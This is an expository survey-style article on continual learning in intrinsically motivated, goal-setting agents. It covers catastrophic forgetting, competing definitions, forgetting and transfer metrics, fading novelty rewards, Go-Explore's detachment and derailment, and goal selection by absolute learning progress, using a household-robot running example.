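# Continual learning in intrinsically motivated agents: keeping and improving skills over a lifetime

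## What continual learning means for an agent that sets its own goals

Continual learning is a machine's ability to keep learning over a long working life without losing what it has already learned. An intrinsically motivated agent is a robot or program that chooses what to practise without an outside task or reward. It chooses using a signal it computes itself, such as the novelty of what it observes or how fast it improves. An agent with both properties would invent its own exercises, become good at them, and keep those skills for years.

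Continual learning and intrinsic motivation are both decades-old ideas. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described how neural networks lose old knowledge when they train on new material. Schmidhuber published designs for curious machines around 1991, and Ring posed the problem of continual reinforcement learning in his 1994 thesis. It is still unclear how well the known remedies for forgetting work when the agent decides what it trains on.

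### A robot that picks its own exercises

Take a household robot with a wheeled base, one arm and a camera, alone in a kitchen. Engineers would normally train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the robot observes the state *s* of its surroundings and takes an action *a*, and a number called the reward comes back. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written π. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward over the long run,

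$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In a modern system a neural network computes the policy, and usually another network estimates the value of each state and action, meaning the reward likely to follow from it.

A robot trained with a reward for one chore learns only that chore. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent that learns to grasp a round object and then cannot grasp a square one. The usual solution is a goal-conditioned policy, π(*s*, *g*), in which the network receives a goal *g* as an extra input alongside the observation. The same network can then be given "drawer open" or "cup on shelf" as its goal.

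*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the outcome and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. If a robot's goal is to open a drawer thirty centimetres, $z_g$ might be the number 30 and $R_g$ a check of the drawer's position against that number. A skill is a goal together with a policy that reaches it. The robot's competence at a skill is the probability that its current policy achieves the goal. If it opens the drawer that far nine times in ten, its competence is 0.9.

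In most multi-goal systems, engineers still write the list of goals. Intrinsic motivation removes the need for that list. Aubret and colleagues illustrate it with a student who does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. Colas and colleagues divide intrinsic motivations into two families. Knowledge-based motivation concerns prediction and rewards a robot for encountering things that fit poorly with what it already knows. Such a robot might open a cupboard because it cannot predict what is inside. Competence-based motivation concerns control, and the robot is rewarded for achieving goals it sets itself, such as folding a towel in half. Colas and colleagues call an agent that generates and pursues its own goals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

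The difference matters for studying forgetting. An autotelic robot has a repertoire of goals it can represent and a policy for reaching them, so an experimenter can test the goals one at a time. A purely knowledge-based robot need not represent goals at all. It can still lose abilities, but it has no list of goals that could be tested to detect the loss.

### Why one network forgets

Suppose the robot practises the drawer for a week and then turns to towels. Each training step nudges the network's weights θ in the direction that reduces the error on towels. The same weights also produce the drawer movements. To a first approximation, one towel step of size α changes the drawer error by

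$$-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{drawer}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{towel}}(\theta).$$

Training on towel folding makes the robot slightly better at drawers if the gradients for the two tasks point in similar directions, but increases the drawer error if they point in opposing directions. One step does little damage, but the robot takes many thousands, and nothing corrects the drift while no drawer data come in. Giving the network the goal as an input does not prevent this, because all goals share the layers behind that input.

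Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of this sort. In *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018) write that it typically causes an abrupt drop in performance on old material and, at worst, overwrites that material completely. They note that people also forget, but gradually, and that new learning rarely destroys what a person has consolidated.

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the objective. An agent with a long life ought to maximise reward over its whole future. Standard episodic training maximises reward only up to the end of the current episode, at some horizon *H*, and drops everything after it:

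$$\text{episodic objective} = \text{lifetime objective} - \text{expected discounted reward from step } H \text{ onwards}.$$

As long as every episode comes from the same fixed distribution, the missing term does no harm, because current episodes are a fair sample of future ones. Once the distribution shifts, the updates favour current conditions. In the paper's example, a taxi meets different traffic at the morning rush, at lunch and in the evening. A driver program that optimises greedily for the current period gets worse at driving in the others. If it recognised that each period makes up a constant share of its future, it would balance its updates across them. However, as the paper acknowledges, the future is generally unknown, so the agent has to work from expectations about it.

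In the common multi-task setting that Khetarpal and colleagues describe, earlier tasks may return, but the agent does not control their order. The household robot has an extra difficulty because it is autotelic and controls that order itself. Its training data shift every time it switches goals, even if the kitchen stays the same.

Any cure for forgetting faces a trade-off between stability, which means keeping old skills, and plasticity, which means being able to learn new ones. This is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. If all the weights are frozen, the robot keeps its drawer skill but can't learn to fold a towel. If the weights change freely, it learns to fold towels at the expense of the drawer skill. The dilemma arises only because resources are limited. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Continual World* that an agent with unlimited memory and computation could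 store all its experience and rehearse all of it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore add scalability as a separate requirement in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that trained a separate network for every chore would forget nothing, but they regard that as contrary to the purpose of the field, which is to learn many things with limited resources.

### Rival definitions of continual learning

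Researchers use "continual learning" to mean several things, and they disagree most about whether the agent has to remember anything.

Parisi and colleagues use continual and lifelong learning as synonyms, defining both as learning over time by taking in new knowledge while retaining earlier knowledge. Aubret and colleagues cite that review but describe continual learning as the agent's ability to "continually train and keep improving skills throughout its lifespan". This definition requires improvement as well as retention. A robot that opened drawers with competence 0.9 in its first month and still does so ten years later has retained the skill but has not kept improving it.

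Khetarpal and colleagues list seven things an autonomous agent should do when it faces an endless stream of tasks. These include retaining earlier abilities, learning online, working without being told which task it faces, learning incrementally with no fixed training set, building later behaviours on earlier ones, and recovering quickly from change. They then loosen the retention requirement, writing that it is "not immediately clear" whether the agent must perform well on everything it has seen. Somebody who learned tennis as a child and has not played since may be poor at it now, and few people would call that a failure of learning. Experiments in this area apply the requirement more strictly. In the standard workflow Pan and colleagues describe, tasks arrive one after another, and the agent is tested on all earlier tasks after each one.

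Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, take another route and leave memory out entirely. In their account a problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Making that precise takes some machinery:

- An agent basis $\Lambda_B$ is a set of fixed behaviours, for instance every possible setting of the weights in one particular network.
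- A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience. Gradient descent is a learning rule in this sense.
- An agent reaches the basis if there is some possible history after which it behaves like one fixed member forever. It has then, in effect, stopped searching.
- A continual learning agent is one that never reaches the basis, and a problem is continual if every optimal agent is of this kind.

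Abel and colleagues' demonstration uses ten small grid worlds with the same squares and moves but different walls and rewards. At each step the active world changes with probability 0.001, and the agent cannot see which one it is in. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values. One kept its step size at 0.1 and the other shrank it towards zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size, which kept learning, earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

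The winning agent never stops learning, but it also constantly forgets. It keeps one table of values and overwrites the old ones when the world changes, so if the first world comes back, the agent has to learn it again. A household robot could therefore satisfy this definition even if it forgot how to open the drawer every time it folded towels, provided it relearned fast enough. Abel and colleagues leave catastrophic forgetting to future work.

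Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, object to Abel and colleagues' definition on several grounds. It defines a class of problems by what the solutions look like, although Abel and colleagues' examples depend on a changing environment. An agent can also meet the definition by switching forever among a finite set of policies, without producing anything new. And if the environment cycles through the same configurations, an agent with a good memory could learn all of them and then stop, so an agent would have to keep learning only if we assume that it forgets.

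That last objection is a good one, although part of it depends on the choice of basis. An agent that remembered all ten grids and only had to recognise which one was active would still be switching among fixed policies, so it counts as a continual learner relative to the original basis. If the basis includes policies that recognise the grid, it no longer does. Abel and colleagues prove that such a change of basis is nearly always available, but argue that a designer's choice of network and computing budget settles the basis in practice. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, adopt the definition and note that changing the policy set or the learning rule can therefore turn a continual problem into an ordinary one, or the reverse.

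Sigaud and colleagues want to isolate open-endedness. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, after any time *t*, it will at some point produce something that observer considers new. For an agent with goals, a learning problem is open-ended if its goals come from such a process, so the number of distinct goals has no limit. They concede that this definition admits trivial cases, such as a robot that counts to ever larger numbers, which a demanding observer has to rule out. An agent can also set its own goals, and so be autotelic, without being open-ended, like a robot that chooses freely among the same twelve chores for the rest of its life.

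Open-endedness by itself does not protect old skills either. Sigaud and colleagues treat this protection as a separate property called lifelong learning, meaning that the agent does not forget how to achieve some goals when it learns to achieve others. They follow Abel in using "continual" without implying that the agent remembers old skills. Pan and colleagues report nearly the opposite usage in the wider literature, where "lifelong" work tends to stress fast adaptation and "continual" work tends to stress avoiding forgetting.

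Abel's definition does not require the household robot to remember anything about the drawer, and open-endedness requires only that new chores keep appearing. Parisi requires the robot to keep the drawer skill, as does Sigaud's lifelong property. Aubret and colleagues add that the skill should ideally improve. An autotelic agent meant to build a repertoire must at least keep its skills, because the repertoire won't grow if the agent loses one skill for each it gains.

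### When forgetting is useful

Keeping everything it has learned may not always help the robot. If the owners replace the kitchen drawers with doors that spring open at a push, a robot with a perfect memory of pulling handles will start each attempt with the wrong movement.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, work out when memory helps and when it hurts. They compare two extreme learners. The joint learner trains on a mixture of the current task and all earlier ones. The independent learner wipes its parameters at each new task and trains only on what is in front of it. Both get the same number of updates, and the score is the average error over the whole lifetime, measured on whatever comes next. The benefit of memory on task *k* is the difference,

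$$TE^k = ALE^k(\text{independent}) - ALE^k(\text{joint}),$$

where *ALE* is the average error during that task. Starting from scratch costs the independent learner a period of poor performance. Mixing in old data saves the joint learner from that, but where old and new tasks conflict it leaves a bias that never goes away. The head start is worth a fixed amount while the bias costs something at every step, so there is a critical task duration beyond which memory does more harm than good. Experiments on image classification and reinforcement learning bore out the prediction. Training on everything one has ever seen, they argue, amounts to a bet that future tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones.

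Lanzillota and colleagues limit this result to cases where only real-time performance counts. Where memory matters for other reasons, they accept the joint learner as the right standard. A robot that collects skills to use later seems to be such a case, at least as long as the objects it learned to handle, such as drawers, don't change.

Wear is a subtler problem than renovation. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, consider a single machine whose dynamics may drift at any time, with no way to go back to earlier conditions. If the robot's shoulder motor slowly weakens, its estimates of how well each movement works go out of date, and the estimates it has not revisited lately are the most out of date. Their remedy is to make it forget on purpose. At each training step the method draws states at random from the whole range of possible states and pulls their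 value estimates towards a neutral baseline *b*:

$$Q(s',a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s',a) + \eta\, b,$$

with η as the rate of forgetting. An estimate that real experience keeps refreshing survives this. One that nothing refreshes sinks to *b*.

They analyze when this should help. Let *D* be the distance between the true value and the baseline. Let *S* be the error in the estimate at its last update, plus the most the true value can have drifted since then. Their bound on the error is smallest with total forgetting if *S* exceeds *D*, and with no forgetting if *D* exceeds *S*. In practice nobody knows which is larger, so they set η between these extremes. Adding the method improved on the underlying algorithm in all six small simulated tasks with drift. It also had the best average rank among the methods they compared, but its lead over PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from fresh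 data, was small and not statistically significant. The method needs a way to sample realistic states, which is hard when the input is a camera image.

The rule also poses a problem for a robot with many skills, because it decays whatever the robot has not visited, whether or not it is out of date. If the robot has not touched a towel for a month and towels have not changed, the drift is zero. *S* is small if the skill was well learned, so according to the analysis, the robot should keep its estimate, but the update erodes it anyway. Störck and colleagues scored the reward collected during training on one drifting task at a time, which does not show whether an unused but valid skill would survive. The case for forgetting therefore covers outdated knowledge but not knowledge that is merely unpractised, and the robot generally has to try a skill again to tell which it is.

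### Measuring what the robot has kept

Wołczyk and colleagues give the formulas that much of the field uses, as part of a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. An experimenter fixes a list of *N* tasks and trains the agent on each in turn for Δ steps, so that the whole run lasts *T* = *N*Δ steps. Write $p_i(t)$ for the success rate on task *i* at time *t*. Average performance is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(t),$$

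and the usual headline figure is its final value, *P*(*T*). Forgetting on task *i* is the success rate when its training ended minus the success rate at the end of the run, and average forgetting is the mean over tasks:

$$F_i = p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T), \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i.$$

Let the household robot learn three skills in this way.

| Skill | Just after its training | At the end | Forgetting |
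|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Put a cup on the shelf | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Fold a towel | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Average performance at the end is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.70, and average forgetting is (0.3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.10. The drawer skill has lost a third of its competence, which the average doesn't show. The last task can never show any forgetting, because its training ends when the run ends, so Pan and colleagues average over the first *N* − 1 tasks. They also count any improvement as zero. Their formula gives the same robot an average forgetting of 0.15.

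A negative $F_i$ would mean that later training had improved an earlier skill, which is what "keep improving" requires. Wołczyk and colleagues' formula allows negative values, but they saw none in their experiments.

Forward transfer measures whether old skills speed up the learning of new ones. It compares the average height of the learning curve on task *i* with that of a reference agent that learns the task alone, from scratch:

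$$FT_i = \frac{AUC_i - AUC_i^{b}}{1 - AUC_i^{b}}, \qquad AUC_i = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{(i-1)\Delta}^{i\Delta} p_i(t)\,dt,$$

where $AUC_i^b$ is the same average for the reference agent. Say the robot averages 0.5 on towels over the whole training period and a beginner averages 0.4. Forward transfer is then 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. Reporting forgetting without it can mislead. Wołczyk and colleagues found that many existing methods dealt with forgetting fairly well and paid for it in forward transfer.

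The forgetting formula needs the moment *i*Δ when training on a task ends, but that moment is fixed only if an experimenter schedules the training. A robot that chooses its own goals might practise the drawer until it succeeds nine times in ten, move on to cups, find that its success rate on the drawer has fallen to 0.4, practise briefly to raise it to 0.6, and then turn to the towels. Forgetting is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if measured from the end of the first drawer session, but 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 if measured from the end of the latest, although the robot's history and ability are the same. Forward transfer is also hard to define, because its integral covers a fixed training interval and it needs a reference run on a goal that the robot may have only just invented. The number of tasks, *N*, is no longer constant either. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that forgetting and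 forward transfer are "not well-defined in a setting with blurry task boundaries", but still reports them for a benchmark with sharp boundaries.

One way out is to measure each skill against its own best. Pan and colleagues list best-so-far performance among the reference points in use, and it gives

$$F_i^{\text{peak}}(t) = \max_{u \le t}\, p_i(u) - p_i(t).$$

It uses no timetable, so the drawer scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 however many sessions the robot has had. If cups and towels are at their peaks, they score 0 and the average of the three is again 0.10.

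Finding each skill's peak performance requires testing every skill at regular intervals, including the ones the robot is ignoring. *CORA* (2021), a benchmark suite, tests all tasks periodically during training, but notes that an agent in the real world would not pause for evaluation. In a simulator, researchers can test a copy of the robot. They can't do this in a real kitchen, and if the robot learns during the test, the test is also practice.

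Noise also inflates the peak measure. Suppose the robot's competence with cups stays at exactly 0.8 and an experimenter tests it twenty times, with ten attempts per test. There is about a 90% chance that at least one test will be perfect, and measured forgetting will then be around 0.2 even though the skill never changed. More attempts per test, or a running average, would reduce this error. Averaging won't correct for the worn shoulder motor, which lowers competence and so counts as forgetting even if the network has lost nothing.

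### The gap in 2019

Aubret and colleagues approached forgetting through their work on exploration. Section 7.5 of their survey discusses agents that learn general skills before they meet any particular task, such as a robot that learns to move about before it learns to fetch things. They saw real progress there, but it was still difficult to learn tasks and skills together without catastrophic forgetting. Remedies existed, but as far as they knew, these had not been "evaluated with IM and on a large number of tasks", where IM means intrinsic motivation.

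Some existing work met one of the claim's two conditions. Aubret and colleagues mention CURIOUS, a 2019 system that reduced forgetting on a small number of tasks by choosing goals according to learning progress, the recent change in competence. They doubted that the approach would scale, because an agent with very many goals might spend most of its effort keeping old skills and have little left for learning new ones.

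In the same year, Parisi and Kanan (2019) described a similar gap from the continual-learning side in *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots*. They called intrinsic motivation crucial for agents that generate their own goals, and observed that the vast majority of continual-learning models aimed to reduce forgetting on simplified classification tasks. Seven years of experiments since then now bear on this gap.

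## How intrinsic motivation itself causes forgetting

Any network can lose old skills when its training data change. Intrinsic motivation makes this worse because it determines when the data change, and in many designs it also removes the reward for a skill once the agent has learned it.

### Rewards that fade

Suppose the household robot gets its reward from novelty. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, analyse a standard bonus of this kind, which depends on how often the agent has visited each state:

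$$r(s') = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s')}}.$$

Here *N*(*s'*) is the number of visits so far and β sets the scale of the reward. With β = 1, the robot receives a reward of 1 the first time it sees the drawer open, 0.1 the hundredth time and 0.01 the ten-thousandth time, while an unexplored cupboard would still give 1. A robot that maximises this reward will learn to open the drawer and later stop opening it.

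In an ordinary task sequence, the reward for opening the drawer stays the same while the robot trains on towels, and the robot gradually loses the drawer skill as a side effect. Under a novelty bonus, training directly lowers the estimated value of opening the drawer, and the lower estimate is correct because the bonus shrinks as the drawer becomes familiar. The robot then stops practising with the drawer, so ordinary forgetting weakens the skill further.

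Bonuses based on surprise also change over time. They typically reward the agent for observations that a second network predicts badly, and that network improves with training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that both kinds of bonus depend on something the policy cannot observe, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards at different times. Standard algorithms assume that this reward does not change. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes a further problem. Value estimates stay high after the bonus for reaching a new area has fallen, so the agent explores too much and may oscillate between neighbouring states.

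Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the policy the visit counts as an extra input, which makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent observes. This improved exploration with several kinds of bonus, but it is unlikely to preserve skills. The robot learned to open the drawer when its drawer count was near zero. If the counts cover the robot's whole life, they only go up, so the policy never receives that input again.

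Keeping the bonus high forever would be no better. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that persistent bonuses make agents re-explore what they already understand and can bias their final policy. For example, a robot whose interest in the drawer never faded might never move on to towels.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, contrasts this fading with hunger. Hunger returns when the body has used up its food, whereas an intrinsic motivation tends to disappear for good once the agent has the knowledge, unless the agent forgets it. But forgetting a skill does not always restore the motivation to relearn it. Baldassarre also distinguishes the component whose knowledge the motivation measures from the component it trains, and the two can forget separately. The drawer skill is stored in the policy, while its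 novelty is measured by a counter or a predictor. A counter forgets nothing, and a predictor may still predict what an open drawer looks like long after the policy has lost the movements, so the robot gets no new reward for relearning them.

### Detachment

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argue that fading rewards and forgetting can together stop exploration. They call this detachment and illustrate it with a hypothetical agent that starts every episode between two mazes, one to the west and one to the east.

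1. The agent happens to enter the west maze. Novelty rewards draw it further in until it can traverse about half of the maze.
2. A few random actions then take it into the east maze. Everything there is new, so its policy shifts east and it explores that maze completely.
3. The nearest remaining novelty is now halfway through the west maze, but training in the east has probably overwritten the route.
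4. The agent can't easily relearn the route, because it has already used up the rewards that first led it there. Nothing near the starting point is new in either direction.

The agent gets stranded because it has both forgotten the route and used up the rewards along it. Fresh rewards could guide it back, and a policy that remembered the route could cross the familiar half of the maze without them and carry on. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, add that the agent would have to maintain an accurate value for a distant place it no longer visits. They consider this especially hard for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behavior.

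An obvious remedy is to let the rewards grow back. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) cites Sutton's 1990 agent Dyna-Q+, which receives a larger bonus for a state the longer it has gone without visiting it. Such a bonus would send the household robot back to check the drawer now and then, which is useful if the kitchen changes. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the same cycle could repeat forever, with the agent relearning the west while it forgets the east. Their objection is strongest if relearning takes as long as learning did. If relearning is quicker, the agent could explore a little further in each cycle. Ecoffet and colleagues also consider a replay buffer, which stores past experience for further training, but it would have to be large enough to still hold the west data when the agent needs them.

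The two mazes are a thought experiment. The closest measurement comes from *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020), which used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can lie hundreds of precise actions apart. An agent with an intrinsic reward got stuck at 6,600 points. A fresh agent that started where the first got stuck reached as many as 14,500. Neither longer training nor a larger network took the original agent past 6,600, and the paper concludes that interference, rather than poor exploration, was holding it back. The fresh agent never had to play the opening, so the result suggests that the early and late parts of the game interfered with each other when one network had to learn both. It does not show that the fading bonus caused this interference, which might also occur with constant rewards.

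### Derailment

An agent can also remember the route perfectly well and still fail to follow it. Most agents find new things by mixing random actions into their behaviour, and those actions also disturb them on the way to places they already know. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment. If a robot replaces each action with a random one with probability ε, its chance of completing *n* steps undisturbed is

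$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε = 0.05, the chance of completing a 100-step route without a random action is about 0.6%. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to 37%, but the robot then explores very little once it arrives. Derailment is different from forgetting, but they look alike from outside because in both cases the agent stops reaching a place it used to reach.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) looked for derailment in a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a novelty bonus never succeeded in a billion frames of training. In all 20 runs, it discovered how to touch the object and how to close both grippers on it. In 18 of them, however, grasping remained at least ten times rarer than touching, even though rare states often carried the highest bonuses. Ecoffet and colleagues take this failure to return to the grasp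 as evidence of derailment, but an agent that kept forgetting the grasp between successes would produce much the same data.

Derailment also matters less over short distances. *When to Go, and When to Explore* (2022) varied the share of random actions in a small grid world of four rooms, and performance dropped only when every action on the way to the goal was random. Exploration after reaching the goal mattered much more. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) switched this later exploration on and off within the same algorithm, in grid worlds and simulated control tasks, and found that it helped agents reach more diverse states.

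### What Go-Explore remembers

Go-Explore, the algorithm that Ecoffet and colleagues built in response, keeps an archive of places outside the network. It groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking each game image to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey. For each cell it stores a state and the best known way of getting there. It then repeats a simple loop:

- Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones such as those it has rarely visited. No cell's probability ever falls to zero.
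- Return to that cell without any deliberate exploration.
- Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
- Add any new cells to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

The archive prevents detachment because training cannot overwrite it, so in the maze example the western frontier would remain available. Returning before exploring prevents derailment because the agent starts taking random actions only after it arrives.

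In 2019, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, while the best intrinsically motivated agents averaged around 11,500. By 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues had found trajectories that scored above human level in all 55 Atari games they tried, and Agent57 had passed the human benchmark on the full Atari set under somewhat easier conditions. Neither result settled whether an agent can keep a large repertoire of skills.

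Go-Explore's archive records the places an agent has reached and how it got there, but this doesn't mean the agent can get there now. In the basic version, the program returns to a place by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which takes no skill. A network learns to reproduce the best routes by imitation only afterwards. A household robot can't restore its surroundings to a saved state.

The version in *First return, then explore* that doesn't use saved states is closer to the robot's situation. It trains a goal-conditioned policy to follow the stored route from cell to cell. With cells based on knowledge of the game, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. This policy does have to retain what it learned, but Ecoffet and colleagues scored it on returning to the highest-scoring cell in the archive, so it is unclear how many of the other cells it could still reach. They note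 that such an agent could track its success rate for every cell, which would be a record of its competence, but they left this for future research.

### Skills that depend on being told apart

Some agents invent skills without any description of an outcome. VIC (Variational Intrinsic Control, 2016) and DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need, 2018) start with arbitrary labels, such as the numbers 1 to 4, and learn a different behaviour for each. The aim is to make the label *G* and the states *S* that the agent visits as informative about each other as possible:

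$$I(G;S) = H(G) - H(G\mid S).$$

The first term is large when the agent uses many labels equally often. The second is small when an observer can tell from the state which label the agent was following. A network called the discriminator plays the observer. It estimates the probability *q*(*g*|*s*) that label *g* produced state *s*, and the agent's reward is

$$r = \log q(g\mid s).$$

With four labels, the reward is log 0.25, or about −1.39, when the discriminator gives each label equal probability. It rises to 0 when the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 1. Training therefore pushes each skill towards states that the other skills don't visit. One skill might end up at the sink and another by the door.

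In their 2019 survey, Aubret and colleagues reported that such an agent could not learn to generate its own goals without unlearning its skills. They wrote that this was why VIC and DIAYN had to keep the distribution of goals uniform.

The reward itself is one likely cause of forgetting, because a good discriminator takes into account how often the agent uses each label. Suppose two skills visit the same spot equally often. If the agent picks both labels equally, each skill receives a reward of log 0.5, about −0.69, at that spot. If it picks one label 99% of the time, the common skill receives about −0.01 there and the rare one about −4.61. An agent that chose its goals by expected reward would then favour the common skill even more. The rare skill would get little practice and low reward, while training on the common skill kept changing the weights they share. Sampling labels uniformly prevents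 this by giving every skill the same amount of practice, but then the agent cannot choose what to practise.

The 2022 survey by Aubret and colleagues describes VIC slightly differently. Choosing skills uniformly is awkward because not every skill can start from every state, so VIC adds a bonus that encourages varied goals. The set of labels can also grow. According to the 2019 survey, a related method, VALOR, learned up to 10 skills when it started with all of them, and up to 100 when the number grew gradually. Other designs add skills one at a time and protect the earlier ones.

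### Goals that change their meaning

A robot with a camera needs a compact way to describe its goals, because comparing images pixel by pixel says little about whether a drawer is open. Many agents learn an encoder *f* that turns an image into a short list of numbers, and reward themselves for getting close to the goal in those numbers:

$$r = -\lVert f(s_g) - f(s)\rVert^2.$$

The encoder usually keeps training as the robot sees more of the world. Suppose it first represents a drawer open by thirty centimetres as 0.8. After a month of working with towels, it might represent the same drawer position as 0.5, and 0.8 might correspond to a drawer pulled out of its frame.

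If the robot stored its goal as an image, it can encode the image again and get 0.5, but its policy learned to open the drawer when it received 0.8. Aubret and colleagues, citing 2021 work by Li and others, warn in the 2022 survey that such changes can disturb a goal-conditioned policy so much that it no longer reaches the goal. They list precautions such as training the encoder before the skills, updating it only at intervals, or forcing it to change slowly.

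If the robot stored only the number 0.8, its goal has changed. This is an inference from how encoders work, not an experimental finding. The change would be hard to detect, because the robot checks its success with the same encoder. It could pull the drawer out of its frame, measure a distance of zero from the goal and record a success.

### Do diverse goals prevent forgetting?

In the same survey, Aubret and colleagues write that agents that choose a diverse set of previously visited states as goals can explore "without facing catastrophic forgetting", because they do not forget their skills. This seems to contradict much of the above.

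These agents store the states they have visited and pick goals from among them, giving extra weight to rare ones. Skew-Fit weights each state by $q(s)^{\alpha}$, where $q(s)$ estimates how common the state is and $\alpha$ is negative. If the robot has spent 90% of its time near the drawer and 10% near the sink, $\alpha = -1$ makes it choose goals near each equally often.

An agent should forget less here than with a novelty bonus, because reaching the state "drawer open" earns the same reward on the thousandth attempt as on the first, as long as the encoder doesn't change. Only the choice of goals changes, and old goals can still be sampled. An agent in the two mazes would keep selecting states at the western frontier and practising the route there.

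However, this protection depends on practice, and each skill gets less of it as the repertoire grows. A robot that makes 200 attempts a day and chooses evenly among 20 goals tries each one ten times a day. With 2,000 goals, it tries each one about once every ten days. Practising one goal can help with similar ones, as opening one drawer helps with the next, but an unusual skill benefits little from practice on other goals. If the store has limited room and discards old states, the robot can no longer choose some goals at all.

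The claim also assumes that one network can hold all the skills at once. Making the network larger may not be enough, since the agent stuck at 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge stayed stuck with a larger network.

The results that Aubret and colleagues compile don't directly test the claim. Most are success rates for reaching the farthest point of a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, and several methods score close to 1. For Skew-Fit, the researchers give the average distance to all goals, which covers the whole repertoire but combines it into a single score. Neither measure shows whether the agent lost particular skills during training.

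Weighting goals by rarity also misses forgotten skills, because the weights depend on how often the robot has been in a state, not on whether it can still get there. If the robot has opened a drawer ten thousand times, that goal counts as common and gets no extra practice, even if the robot can no longer open the drawer.

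## Choosing goals by learning progress, so that forgotten skills are practised again

An agent needs a record of its successes and failures to notice that it has forgotten a skill. When it chooses goals by learning progress, it uses this record to estimate its competence at each goal, and practises the goals whose estimates have changed most recently by the largest amounts. If decreases count as well as increases, a skill that starts to decline gets extra practice.

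### Counting losses as well as gains

Write $C_g(t)$ for the agent's competence at goal *g* at time *t*. Learning progress is the change in competence over a recent window of length Δ, and absolute learning progress is the size of that change:

$$LP_g(t) = C_g(t) - C_g(t-\Delta), \qquad ALP_g(t) = \lvert C_g(t) - C_g(t-\Delta)\rvert.$$

With *N* goals to choose from, the agent picks goal *g* with probability

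$$p(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{ALP_g}{\sum_{j} ALP_j}.$$

A share ε of its attempts goes to goals chosen uniformly at random. The rest goes to goals in proportion to their absolute progress.

Suppose the household robot has three goals and makes 20% of its choices at random, which gives each goal about 6.7%. Its competence at opening the drawer has stayed at 0.9, towel folding has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, and putting a cup on the shelf has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The robot divides the remaining 80% in proportion to the absolute changes of 0, 0.3 and 0.2, so the drawer gets none of it, the towels get 48% and the cup gets 32%. A rule based on signed progress would give all 80% to the towels, because only that skill improved.

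| Goal | Earlier | Now | Share with absolute progress | Share with signed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the drawer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7% | 7% |
| B: fold a towel | 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | 87% |
| C: put a cup on the shelf | 0.8 | 0.6 | 39% | 7% |

If the extra practice works, competence with cups rises again. That rise also counts as progress, so the agent keeps practising until the skill levels off.

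In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues trace the use of learning progress in artificial agents to the 1990s, when it rewarded improvements in prediction. In 2007, researchers proposed applying it to competence. When chance limits success, learning progress is a better guide than the simpler rule of choosing goals of medium difficulty. If somebody locks the drawer half the time, the robot's success rate will stay near 0.5 however well it pulls. Under the simpler rule, it would keep practising the drawer even though it can't improve, whereas its learning progress there would be about zero.

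### A robot arm that returned to a slipping skill

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, tested the absolute version on a simulated robot arm facing two cubes on a table. They defined four kinds of goal, which they call modules:

- Reach: move the gripper to a point in space.
- Push: slide a cube to a point on the table.
- Pick and Place: put a cube at a point in space.
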